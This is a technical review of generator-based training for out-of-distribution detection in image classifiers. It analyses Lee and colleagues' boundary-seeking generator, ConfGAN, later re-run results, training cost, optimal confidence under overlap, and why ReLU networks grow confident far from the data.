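Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on images from each OOD test dataset and reported the best test result for each method. This favors the method with more settings to try. Joint training had 126 combinations, while ordinary training, which has no β, had six.

By a rough calculation, that could give joint training an unearned lead of about 4 points of AUROC. Suppose the settings made no real difference and AUROC varied between runs only by chance, following a normal distribution with the standard deviation of 3.2 points that Zhan and colleagues found for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on SVHN. The best of six runs would then beat the average by about 4 points, and the best of 126 by about 8. The difference is small next to the reported gain on LSUN, where the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose from 40.7% to 75.1%.

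The low baseline is a bigger worry, since an AUROC of 40.7% is worse than guessing. On SVHN, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 46.6%, and joint training raised this to 66.8%. The ordinary classifier of Hein and colleagues reached 85% on the same pair of datasets. Joint training therefore improved an unusually bad baseline, but the result was still well below what a better network achieved without it.

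Some of the baseline AUROCs also look odd next to the paper's other figures. On SVHN against LSUN, the ordinary VGG network had a TNR of 46.3% and an AUROC of 61.8%. AlexNet, an older design that Lee and colleagues also tested, had almost the same TNR, 44.6%, but an AUROC of 89.8%. One possible explanation is that many images from both datasets got a confidence that rounded to exactly 100%, and the calculation counted tied pairs as errors, which would make the AUROC too low. If half of the LSUN scenes and 90% of the SVHN digits were tied at 100%, for example, 45% of all pairs would be ties, and counting them as errors instead of half-right would lower the AUROC by 22.5 points. Some of the AUROC gain from joint training would then come from fewer ties rather than better ranking. The TNR gains would not be affected, because the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would normally lie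 below the tied scores.

### Later re-runs

Several later papers reran the boundary-seeking method to compare it with their own. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings and a wide residual network, a more modern design than VGG. It tested a single classifier on all the OOD test sets, without tuning it separately for each. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.1% with ordinary training and 89.6% with the generator.

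In that re-run, the detector had to reject more familiar photos to catch 95% of the OOD images after training with the generator (37.3%) than after ordinary training (32.3%). Training the same network briefly on a large, varied collection of real web images then raised its AUROC to 97.2%.

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) re-ran the method, and the results depended on the dataset. With SVHN as the familiar data, training with the generator improved AUROC on five of six OOD test sets. With CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC on all six, including a drop from 96.8% to 73.0% on uniform noise. The paper's summary that the method clearly outperforms the baseline doesn't fit the CIFAR-10 figures. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator, because the networks also differed. A residual network trained with the generator didn't reach an acceptable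 error rate, so the re-run compared a VGG network trained with the generator to an ordinary residual network. On MNIST, where both used the same small network, the average AUROC over five test sets rose from 96.3% to 98.1%.

In *UQGAN*, Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) avoided this problem by giving every method the same classifier. They trained it on half of the classes in a dataset and used the other half, along with several other datasets, as OOD images. The unseen classes are harder to recognise as OOD because they come from the same collection of photos as the training classes. The generator raised or lowered AUROC by at most about 1.5 points.

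Only *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) re-ran both generators. It started from classifiers that had already finished ordinary training and used a far larger generator, BigGAN, for the ImageNet tests. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included the boundary-seeking method in a comparison on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

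The next table lists the average AUROCs. The test sets differ between papers, so the figures are comparable within a row but only loosely across rows.

| Source | Familiar data | Ordinary training | Boundary-seeking generator | ConfGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 42.3% | 71.3% | |
| *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 89.6% | |
| *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 69.3% | |
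| *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* | SVHN | 95.6% | 97.7% | |
| *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 82.6% | |
| Oberdiek and colleagues | CIFAR-10, five classes | 72.5% | 73.3% | |
| Oberdiek and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 100 classes | 61.5% | 60.0% | |
| Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 76.5% | 75.8% | 77.7% |
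| Zheng and colleagues | ImageNet | 74.7% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 76.5% | 69.2% | |
| Liao and colleagues | ImageNet, 100 classes | 90.0% | 67.0% | |

None of the re-runs comes near the original gain of 29 points on CIFAR-10, mainly because ordinary training did much better in the re-runs. Ordinary classifiers had an AUROC of 72% to 93% in the four CIFAR-10 re-runs, compared with 42% in the original. The classifier trained with the generator also had a higher AUROC in all four than Lee and colleagues' own. With a sound baseline, the boundary-seeking generator added at most a point or two on these photo datasets and often lowered the AUROC.

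The re-runs are also biased, because each comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, which gave researchers little reason to spend effort on making the older one work. The default settings in the 2018 re-run may suit VGG better than a wide residual network. Still, five groups using different networks and code found small gains or losses on photos, so poor tuning seems unlikely to explain all of their results. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) suggests a more basic cause, the lack of variety in the generated samples.

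ConfGAN's results held up better, though the evidence is a single re-run. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it beat the boundary-seeking generator on all three familiar datasets, by 6.6 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 10.3 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain is about half of what Sricharan and Srivastava reported, if their 12% means 12 points.

On average, ConfGAN beat ordinary training by only one to two and a half points of AUROC, but results varied widely with the test set and how its images were prepared. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, TNR at 95% TPR on shrunken LSUN scenes was 48% after ordinary training, 58% with the boundary-seeking generator and 85% with ConfGAN. On SVHN's house numbers, the figures were 51%, 14% and 43%, so both generators made the classifier worse at rejecting them. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ConfGAN rejected 61% of LSUN scenes that were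 cropped to size but only 22% of those that were shrunk.

Zheng and colleagues' tables also include a detector that needs no extra training. It thresholds an ordinary classifier's largest class score before the softmax, which discards the overall level of the scores. On CIFAR-10 this rejected 66% of OOD images on average, compared with 50% for ordinary confidence and 68% for ConfGAN. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it rejected more than ConfGAN did. Changing the score therefore gives most of ConfGAN's benefit to someone who only needs to filter inputs, but it leaves the classifier's stated confidence unchanged.

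### The best results in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods that generate OOD images do much better than either of these two. Zheng and colleagues' method splits the generator's random inputs into two separate regions. It treats images from one region as familiar and images from the other as OOD, even if they aren't truly unfamiliar. The classifier is trained to tell the two groups apart while the first group is matched to the real data. With BigGAN as the generator, average TNR at 95% TPR was 91% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100.

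In 2025, Liao and colleagues raised the share of OOD images rejected on CIFAR-100 to 89%, with an AUROC of 97.4%, the best of the 14 methods they compared. On the same test sets, ordinary confidence rejected 20% and the boundary-seeking method 13%. Their OOD images come from a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The diffusion model had learned from a large outside collection, while Lee and colleagues' generator learned only from the classifier's training images, so the gap can't be attributed to a better training objective alone.

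Results also vary by dataset. Liao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier rejected at least 94% of the images in four of its five test sets, but only 59% of those from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their method rejected an average of 65% of unfamiliar images, compared with 52% using ordinary confidence.

Unfamiliar photos that closely resemble the familiar ones remain hard to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Zheng and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 91.2% but accepted 43% of the CIFAR-100 photos as familiar. On the same pair, Zhan and colleagues' alternative loss reached 87.0% in 2026, no higher than the 87.3% of the ordinary residual network in the 2019 re-run.

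## Does the contest slow the learning of the original task?

Training against a generator takes more computation per step. The classifier may also need more steps to reach a given accuracy, and its final accuracy may be lower. These effects don't have to occur together. For example, a classifier could learn as much per step as before and end up just as accurate, while the whole run takes three times as long.

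### More computation per step

An ordinary training step runs a batch of images forward through the classifier, then computes gradients backward through its layers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, the whole step takes about three.

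One round of joint training takes about eight units of classifier computation, where a unit is one forward pass on a batch. To update the generator, the classifier processes a batch of generated images and passes gradients back to the pixels, which takes two units because its own weights need no gradients. Updating the classifier takes three units for a real batch and three for a generated batch. By the same count, the discriminator needs eight of its own units. The generator needs five, since it makes three batches and learns from one of them.

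If the discriminator and the generator each take a tenth as much computation to run as the classifier, the round takes 9.3 units, about three times as much as an ordinary step. If all three networks take the same amount, the round takes 21 units, or seven times as much. These figures are rough, and real running times also depend on the hardware and the code. The extra computation ends with training, because the finished classifier is no larger and runs without the other two networks.

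Searching for each failure input separately can take much more compute than using a trained generator. Every step of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels, so a 40-step search takes 80 passes before the classifier trains on the result. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) found that, on CIFAR-10, training with a network that produced the perturbations was nearly twice as fast per epoch (one pass through the training data) as training with PGD. A version that fitted a separate distribution of perturbations to each image was nearly five times slower than PGD. These perturbations were small changes to training photos, but the generator is faster because it replaces a repeated search with a single pass, so the speedup should carry over to generated OOD images.

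Choosing the settings can take more computation than the training itself. If each joint run takes three times as much computation as an ordinary run, trying Lee and colleagues' 126 combinations of settings takes 63 times as much as trying the six for ordinary training.

### The best possible classifier when generated and real images overlap

Suppose the generator sometimes produces images that also occur in the real data. A confident, correct prediction on such an image lowers the cross-entropy, but spreading probability evenly across the classes lowers the penalty. The classifier can give only one prediction for the image, so it can't minimize both terms.

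The best compromise follows from the confidence loss. Let p_in(x) be the density of real inputs at x, p_G(x) the density of generated ones, and p(y|x) the true probability of class y for a real input at x. If the classifier gives class y the probability q_y, the loss at x is, apart from a constant,

$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\left[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{\beta\,p_G(x)}{K}\right]\log q_y$$

The brackets hold one weight per class. A sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities q are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to p_in(x) + βp_G(x), so the best possible classifier gives

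$$q_y = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \beta\,p_G(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta\,p_G(x)}$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the same formula for any source of OOD training inputs. The answer is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and an even spread, and the weights depend only on the ratio r = βp_G(x)/p_in(x). For an unambiguous input, where one class has a true probability of 1, the confidence is (1 + r/K)/(1 + r). With ten classes, this gives:

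| Ratio r | Best possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.18 |

Overlap lowers the classifier's confidence but doesn't change its top class, because the formula adds the same amount to every class and then divides them all by the same number. A classifier with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation would therefore lose no accuracy, even if the generator copied the training data.

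The average loss of confidence is also limited. Both densities integrate to one, so the average of p_G/p_in over real inputs can't exceed 1, and the average of r can't exceed β. Confidence falls more and more slowly as r grows, so average confidence is lowest when the generator copies the data distribution exactly. On unambiguous data with ten classes, the best possible classifier therefore has an average confidence of at least 92% when β = 0.1, and at least 55% when β = 1. Confidence on a single image can be well below these averages if the generator produces that image far more often than it occurs in the data.

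Accuracy can still suffer in practice, because overlap divides the gap between any two classes by 1 + r. Take a blurred photo that is a cat with probability 0.55 and a dog with probability 0.45. With r = 1 and ten classes, the best answer becomes 0.325 for cat and 0.275 for dog. The gap has halved from 0.10 to 0.05, so an error of 0.06 in estimating it is now enough to change the label. A small network may also have to use some of its capacity to recognize generated images instead of telling classes apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that convergence to the ideal can be infinitely slow, so optimisation may stop far from it.

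A limited training set can also weaken the effect of overlap. The formula assumes infinitely many real images, but the classifier trains on a finite set, and a generated image almost never matches one of them pixel for pixel. A flexible network can therefore stay confident on every training photo while being unsure about generated images close to them. Like those generated images, test photos fall between the training photos, so the classifier may lose more confidence on test photos than on training photos.

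A reject class protects accuracy less. When trained with the same weight β, the best possible classifier gives "none of the known classes" a probability of r/(1 + r). The reject class becomes the top answer once r exceeds 1 for an unambiguous photo, or 0.55 for the blurred cat.

### Final accuracy

Lee and colleagues report the accuracy of their VGG networks on familiar test images under each kind of training:

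| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.14% | 93.82% |
| Penalty on images from an ordinary generative adversarial network | 80.27% | 94.08% |
| Joint training | 81.39% | 93.81% |
| Joint training with the extra term for variety | 80.60% | 94.05% |
| Penalty on real outliers | 80.56% | 94.23% |

With joint training, the classifier correctly labelled 125 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos and about three fewer of the 26,032 SVHN digits. Lee and colleagues say the methods differ by at most 1%, but the gap on CIFAR-10 is 1.25 percentage points.

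It is doubtful that the gap is a real improvement. With only 10,000 test photos, each accuracy has an error of about 0.4 points, which probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But joint training may also have scored higher because it had more settings to try. Adding the term for variety cut the gain to 0.46 points. The results are good evidence that joint training doesn't cause a large loss of accuracy in these networks, but they only weakly support a gain.

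A small gain would not be surprising, though. When r is the same for all training images, the best classifier's outputs are exactly the targets used in label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all classes. Label smoothing often helps networks that fit their training data too closely, and a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy had plenty of room to improve.

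That low starting point also makes the result limited evidence about stronger classifiers. An ordinary wide residual network in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments reached 95.16% accuracy. In the 2019 re-run, the residual network trained with the generator had an unacceptable error rate. This is the clearest sign of harm to the original task, though poor settings could be the cause.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, got better results with an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects in a photo and names them. Training with Lee and colleagues' generator and β = 0.1 changed the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and naming the right objects, from 48.7 to 48.5 on PASCAL VOC, a set of photos with 20 kinds of object, and from 31.2 to 31.4 on photos of driving scenes. For comparison, the scores of Du and colleagues' own method had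 a standard deviation of up to 0.2 between runs.

Even so, they call the generator approach unstable, and their CIFAR-10 detection results partly support this. The generator approach had an average AUROC of 89.6% with a wide residual network but 54.1%, close to guessing, with a DenseNet. These results don't include the accuracy of the classifier trained with the generator.

Sricharan and Srivastava report no accuracy on the original task for ConfGAN, so it is unclear whether the contest slows learning there. Their confidence-seeking generator may interfere more with what the classifier is learning. The classifier probably did not become unsure about everything, because its AUROC improved. But AUROC here measures only how well the classifier ranks familiar photos above unfamiliar ones, so it can improve even if the classifier still confuses cats with dogs.

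The penalty seems harmless when the images it is applied to are unlike the familiar data. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained wide residual networks with the same penalty at β = 1, using a large collection of real photos instead of a generator. Accuracy went from 95.16% to 95.06% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 77.19% on CIFAR-100. With a reject class, accuracy was 95.21% and 77.61%. Fine-tuning with a different penalty, which acts on the overall level of the scores, lowered accuracy more, to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and 73.47% on CIFAR-100.

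Training on outliers that overlap with familiar images can lower the detector's score on the original task. Du and colleagues also made outliers by blending two familiar objects, and trained the detector to spread its confidence evenly across the classes on these blends. When every mixing proportion was equally likely, the detector's score fell from 48.7 to 46.9. When they drew the proportions from a distribution that favors lopsided blends, it fell to 44.3. In the standard form of these distributions, about 20% of blends from the first are at least 90% one object, compared with about 48% from the second. The blends that looked more like real objects did more harm, which is consistent with the overlap formula. The score can fall even when the top class for each box stays the same, because average precision also depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence.

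### How opposing gradients can delay learning

Even if final accuracy is the same, the classifier may take longer to reach it. Early in training, it has few features that separate real images from generated ones, so it may respond to both in much the same way. Each update then pushes the same scores up for real images and down for generated ones.

Suppose a ten-class network gives a real photo of a frog and a generated image identical scores, and that its confidence in "frog" is p for both. By the gradients given earlier, the cross-entropy pushes the frog score up by 1 − p and the penalty pushes it down by β(p − 0.1). The net push is:

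| Confidence in "frog" | Cross-entropy alone | With β = 0.1 | With β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.70 |

At the start, when every class has a probability of 0.1, the penalty has no effect. It begins to slow learning as the classifier becomes more confident. The net push on confidence reaches zero at 0.92 for β = 0.1 and 0.55 for β = 1, the same limits as for a generator that copies the data. A network that can't tell two images apart must give both the same confidence, so its confidence stalls at that limit until it learns a feature that separates the images.

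The delay depends heavily on β. If the updates change the scores directly and in very small steps, reaching 50% confidence takes about 3% more training with β = 0.1 and 70% more with β = 1. These figures are pessimistic, since real networks can start to separate the two images well before reaching 50% confidence. The delay here affects only confidence, because "frog" is the top class from the first update onward. In a real network, though, weaker gradients could also slow learning of the features that distinguish frogs from other animals.

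The two generators interfere with learning the original task to different degrees. If the classifier first learns to recognize frogs by green patches, ConfGAN's generator can earn its reward with images of green patches. The classifier's next updates then weaken its response to green, even on real frogs, so it has to learn another feature that distinguishes frogs from green patches. This may produce better features, but it takes time. The boundary-seeking generator attacks such early features less directly. Neither generator interferes much at first, because both start untrained and their early images look like noise.

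### Ways to reduce the interference

A smaller β proportionally weakens the opposing gradient, but it also weakens the pressure to correct failures. Du and colleagues tested this trade-off for their own method, which draws artificial outliers from the edges of each class in the network's internal features instead of using a generator. Its penalty acts on the overall level of the scores. At weights of up to 0.15, the object detector's score stayed between 48.5 and 48.9. At a weight of 0.5, it fell to 36.4 and OOD detection also failed, with the detector accepting 99% of unfamiliar objects at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The safe range of weights would probably differ for generated images because the penalty is different.

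Another option is to train the classifier alone at first and add the penalty once it has useful features. Du and colleagues varied the start between iterations 2,000 and 16,000 of an 18,000-iteration run. The score on the original task stayed between 48.4 and 49.0, so starting early did it no lasting harm. Starting early did hurt OOD detection. The classifier accepted 60% of unfamiliar objects with the earliest start and 50% with a start at iteration 10,000. They attribute this to the early features, which don't separate the classes well enough to locate their edges. That reason is specific to their method, but a boundary-seeking generator has a similar problem while the classifier's uncertainty is not yet informative.

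A delayed start adds computation only if it lengthens the whole run. *ARES* (2025), another method that synthesizes outliers, trains for 500 epochs, including 200 of pre-training, but its detection results held up when training was shortened to match competing methods.

The discriminator can also reduce interference, as in ConfGAN, where it lowers p_G where p_in is high and so raises the limit on confidence. In Lee and colleagues' method, the discriminator instead raises p_G in those regions, which lowers the limit.

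*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021) adds two safeguards to joint training with a boundary-seeking generator. One is to keep separate batch normalization statistics for generated images, which improved performance in the paper's experiments. Batch normalization is a common layer that subtracts the batch average from each internal value and divides by the standard deviation, so adding generated images to a batch can change the normalized values of the real ones. Suppose a feature averages 2 on real images and 0 on generated ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In a batch of only real images, a real image with the value 3 is normalized to 1.0. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the same image is normalized to 1.41.

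The other safeguard is an extra classifier update on real images alone at the end of each round, to correct for too much emphasis on generated images. By the earlier count, this raises the classifier's share of the computation from eight units to eleven.

### What is known about learning speed

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Sricharan and Srivastava give learning curves, which would show accuracy after each epoch. Lee and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs, and the jointly trained networks matched the ordinary ones by the end, so any delay had disappeared by then. Joint training could still have been well behind at epoch 20, which would matter to someone who can't train for the full 100 epochs.

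Studies of adversarial training with small perturbations have found that it needn't slow learning and can speed it up. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) proves that for logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer, the loss on perturbed examples falls at a rate of (ln t)²/t after t steps, much as in ordinary training. Adversarial training needs only polynomially many steps to separate the classes by a wide margin, while ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), neural networks trained on perturbed examples also learned to classify the unaltered examples faster, and larger perturbations sped up learning more.

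A two-class case suggests why. If the correct class leads by 3 in score, its probability is 95.3% and the gradient on the score is 0.047. If a perturbation reduces the lead to 2, the gradient rises to 0.119, so the network learns about 2.5 times as much from that training image. The update still favors the correct class, because a slightly altered image of a cat keeps the label "cat".

These results may not transfer to generated OOD images, because the penalty on those images works against the cross-entropy, lowering confidence instead of helping to raise it. *Is Supervised Learning With Adversarial Features Provably Better Than Sole Supervision?* (2019) argues theoretically that an adversarial term can speed up supervised learning near the optimum, where ordinary training slows down. But its setting doesn't include a generator of failure inputs either.

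For a related reason, the known trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not transfer. Networks trained to withstand small perturbations often become less accurate on unaltered images. Suppose 90% of the images in a dataset are cats with a brightness of 0.40, the rest are dogs with a brightness of 0.50, and an attacker can change brightness by 0.10. A boundary at 0.45 classifies every unaltered image correctly, but the attacker can push any image across it. Labeling every image a cat is correct 90% of the time, with or without the attacker. Robustness to the attack therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 100% to 90%, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

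The confidence penalty creates no such conflict, since an even spread of probability doesn't favor any class. Where training on OOD images does reduce accuracy, better optimisation, more data or a larger network could in principle recover it. Training on failures doesn't always reduce accuracy in other settings either. A classifier that screens text for injuries kept its performance on ordinary inputs after training on failures that people had found.

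### Changing the loss partway through training

A delayed penalty changes the loss in the middle of training, which may itself cause instability. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) compared methods that change the loss partway with methods that keep one loss throughout. Their own loss, which stays the same throughout, adds an "unknown" class and penalizes the network when a wrong class gets more probability than "unknown". It doesn't use a generator, so the network learns to use the extra class from training examples it finds difficult.

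Each network was trained for 300 epochs with five random seeds. Each cell below gives the average accuracy, followed by the expected calibration error. Self-adaptive training and contrastive training change the loss partway through training.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Socrates loss | Self-adaptive training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 88.5% / 9.1% | 88.4% / 4.4% | 88.3% / 9.0% | 87.9% / 9.6% |
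| SVHN, VGG | 97.2% / 1.6% | 97.3% / 2.5% | 97.2% / 0.6% | 19.6% / 0.6% |
| Food-101, residual network | 78.3% / 7.3% | 77.7% / 0.8% | 13.5% / 81.0% | 73.6% / 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 72.1% / 13.2% | 71.3% / 3.5% | 66.1% / 12.2% | 72.4% / 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | 77.8% / 10.2% | 77.4% / 2.9% | 75.4% / 8.6% | 77.9% / 10.4% |

In both methods that change the loss, the loss spiked at the epoch of the change on every dataset and network, and the calibration error fluctuated around then. Some runs failed outright, including all five seeds of contrastive training on SVHN. Their accuracy was 19.6%, which is what a network gets by labeling every digit a 1. Their calibration error was low only because their confidence was about as low as their accuracy.

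Using a single loss throughout training doesn't guarantee stability, however. Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, averaged 66.1% accuracy on SVHN with a standard deviation of 42.4 points. Those figures fit three runs at about 97% and two stuck at 19.6%, yet Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues list focal loss among the methods that converged on every dataset. Ordinary cross-entropy was also unstable when they fine-tuned a large pre-trained network on CIFAR-100, averaging 71.0% with a standard deviation of 19.2 points. The Socrates loss reached 91.8% there, with almost no variation. The methods also differ in more than the timing of their losses, so the change of loss may not explain all the failures. Du and colleagues added their penalty partway through training with no visible harm to the final score.

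The Socrates loss didn't noticeably slow learning. By epoch 150, it had often reached a better combination of accuracy and calibration than the competing methods. Its final accuracy was slightly below that of cross-entropy in four of the five rows, by at most 0.8 points. An explicit uncertainty term can therefore do little harm to learning the original task, at least when the training examples are fixed. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues leave OOD inputs to future work. Joint training would be harder to keep steady, even with a fixed loss formula, because the generator changes the penalized images in every round.

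## Does low confidence near the data spread to inputs far away?

A boundary-seeking generator makes OOD images close to the training data, but the finished classifier may receive inputs of any kind. Lee and colleagues expected that a classifier trained to be unsure all around the familiar data would also be unsure further out. They offered this as an intuition and illustrated it with a two-dimensional test.

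Lee and colleagues tested a classifier with two hidden layers of 500 units on two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points in the plane. They trained it with the confidence loss on 100 OOD points scattered over a square. When the square ran from −50 to 50 on both axes, the classifier stayed overconfident in the empty areas near the clouds. When it ran from −20 to 20, the classifier was confident only on the clouds and unsure everywhere else in the larger square, including the 84% that had no training points.

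The small square has one OOD point per 16 units of area and the large one has one per 100. Matching the small square's density would take 625 points in the large square, and Lee and colleagues accept that more points there should work too. But they argue that the number of points needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The larger range has 6.25 times the volume of the smaller one in two dimensions and about 9,500 times the volume in ten, and a small colour photo has 3,072 dimensions.

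### Why confidence grows with distance in ReLU networks

The classifiers in these experiments are ReLU networks, and a theorem by Hein and colleagues limits how far from the data their confidence can stay low. Multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number makes the network's confidence in some class approach 100%. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and the usual kinds of pooling. It applies to the finished weights, so it holds whether or not training included OOD inputs.

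The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.
2. As α grows, the input moves outward along a ray. It can't leave a convex region and come back later, because the segment between the two visits would have to lie inside the region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
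3. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k holds the slopes of the score and a_k is a constant. If no two classes have the same slopes, two scores can grow equally fast only when x is exactly perpendicular to the difference between their slopes. Such inputs take up no volume, so for almost every x a single score grows fastest.
4. The lead of that class over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its probability is

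$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, which leaves a probability of 1.

The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. This condition can fail in a region where all the units in some layer output zero, because the scores there don't depend on the input. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking the condition in every region that stretches to infinity, and they leave open how training could make a network do so.

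Suppose there are two classes, and along one ray the gap between their scores is 0.1 times the distance from the origin. Suppose also that training on OOD points at distance 10 lowers the gap by 1 everywhere. The gap at those points is then zero, so the classifier is completely unsure there.

| Distance | Confidence with a gap of 0.1 × distance | Confidence after lowering the gap by 1 |
|---|---|---|
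| 10 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

The training corrects the confidence at distance 10 but has almost no effect at distance 50. Flattening the slope would help much more. With a slope of 0.001, confidence is 0.51 at distance 50 and doesn't reach 0.73 until distance 1,000. The theorem rules out keeping confidence low at unlimited distance, but it doesn't determine how far away confidence becomes high.

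Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. The score of class k is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points x_l:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

In an RBF network, every basis function is close to zero far from all the training points, so every score is also close to zero and the probabilities are nearly even. Hein and colleagues prove that the gap between two scores is at most A e^(−γr²), where r is the distance to the nearest training point and A bounds the total difference between the weights of any two classes. With two classes, A = 10 and γ = 1, this bound allows confidence up to 0.975 at distance 1, but only 0.546 at distance 2 and 0.5003 at distance 3. The architecture therefore produces low confidence far from the data without any OOD training.

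### Images can't be infinitely far away

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an image can't move outward forever. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels are at most about 55 units apart, but that can be far enough for confidence to become high. With the slope of 0.1 from the example, the confidence at that distance is 0.996.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For ordinary classifiers, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. The scaled inputs are no longer valid images, so the researchers also tested them with pixel values clipped to the range from 0 to 1. A factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values past 1, so the clipped image is mostly white. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the clipped images.

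They repeated the test with classifiers trained to give low confidence on noise. On CIFAR-10 the median factor rose to 45.3, and only 3.4% of the clipped images got more than 95% confidence. On SVHN the median factor rose from 28.1 to 49.8, but 50.2% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence. Training on OOD inputs can therefore move the overconfident region outward, in some cases almost entirely out of the range of valid images.

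### Two toy experiments with opposite results

Vernekar and colleagues tested whether low confidence near the data spreads to distant inputs in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They placed two Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and counted everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD. Their network had two layers of 500 units, like Lee and colleagues' classifier. They trained it with the confidence loss on OOD points closely surrounding the two classes, then tested it on points from a square spanning −50 to 50 on each axis.

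The classifier was highly confident about many of the distant points. A second classifier, trained on the same points with a reject class, rejected the distant points. The results were similar with other numbers of hidden units, other input dimensions and sigmoid units in place of ReLU. The sigmoid networks gave fewer extreme answers because a sigmoid's output is bounded. When the OOD training points came from the whole large square, both kinds of classifier worked.

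The width of the OOD zone can explain why low confidence spread in one experiment and not in the other. Lee and colleagues' small square surrounds the clouds with a wide zone of OOD points, while Vernekar and colleagues used only points close to the classes. A wide zone constrains the slope of the scores as well as their value, and the slope matters because of how ReLU networks extrapolate. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small ReLU networks to fit simple curves and found that beyond the data the networks typically continued the trend at its edge.

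Suppose the gap between the two class scores falls from 5 at the edge of a class to 0 one unit further out, where the OOD points lie. If the trend continues, the gap reaches −5 after another unit, and the classifier is 99.3% confident in the other class. The loss doesn't penalize this confidence because there are no OOD points there. If OOD points also fill the next ten units, the loss forces the gap to level off near 0. A remaining slope of 0.01 would then raise the gap to only 0.4 over the following 40 units, giving a confidence of 60%.

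This explanation fits both results, although neither experiment tested it. Both results are illustrations, shown as pictures without error rates or repeated runs. Vernekar and colleagues' experiment is the better match for judging the boundary-seeking generator, because that generator is supposed to produce points close to the data, not across a wide zone around it.

The formula for the best possible classifier doesn't determine its confidence far from the training data either. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the probability that an input is in-distribution is defined only where familiar or OOD training inputs can occur. Anywhere else, the prediction doesn't affect the expected loss. They therefore suggest using OOD training data that can fall anywhere in the input space.

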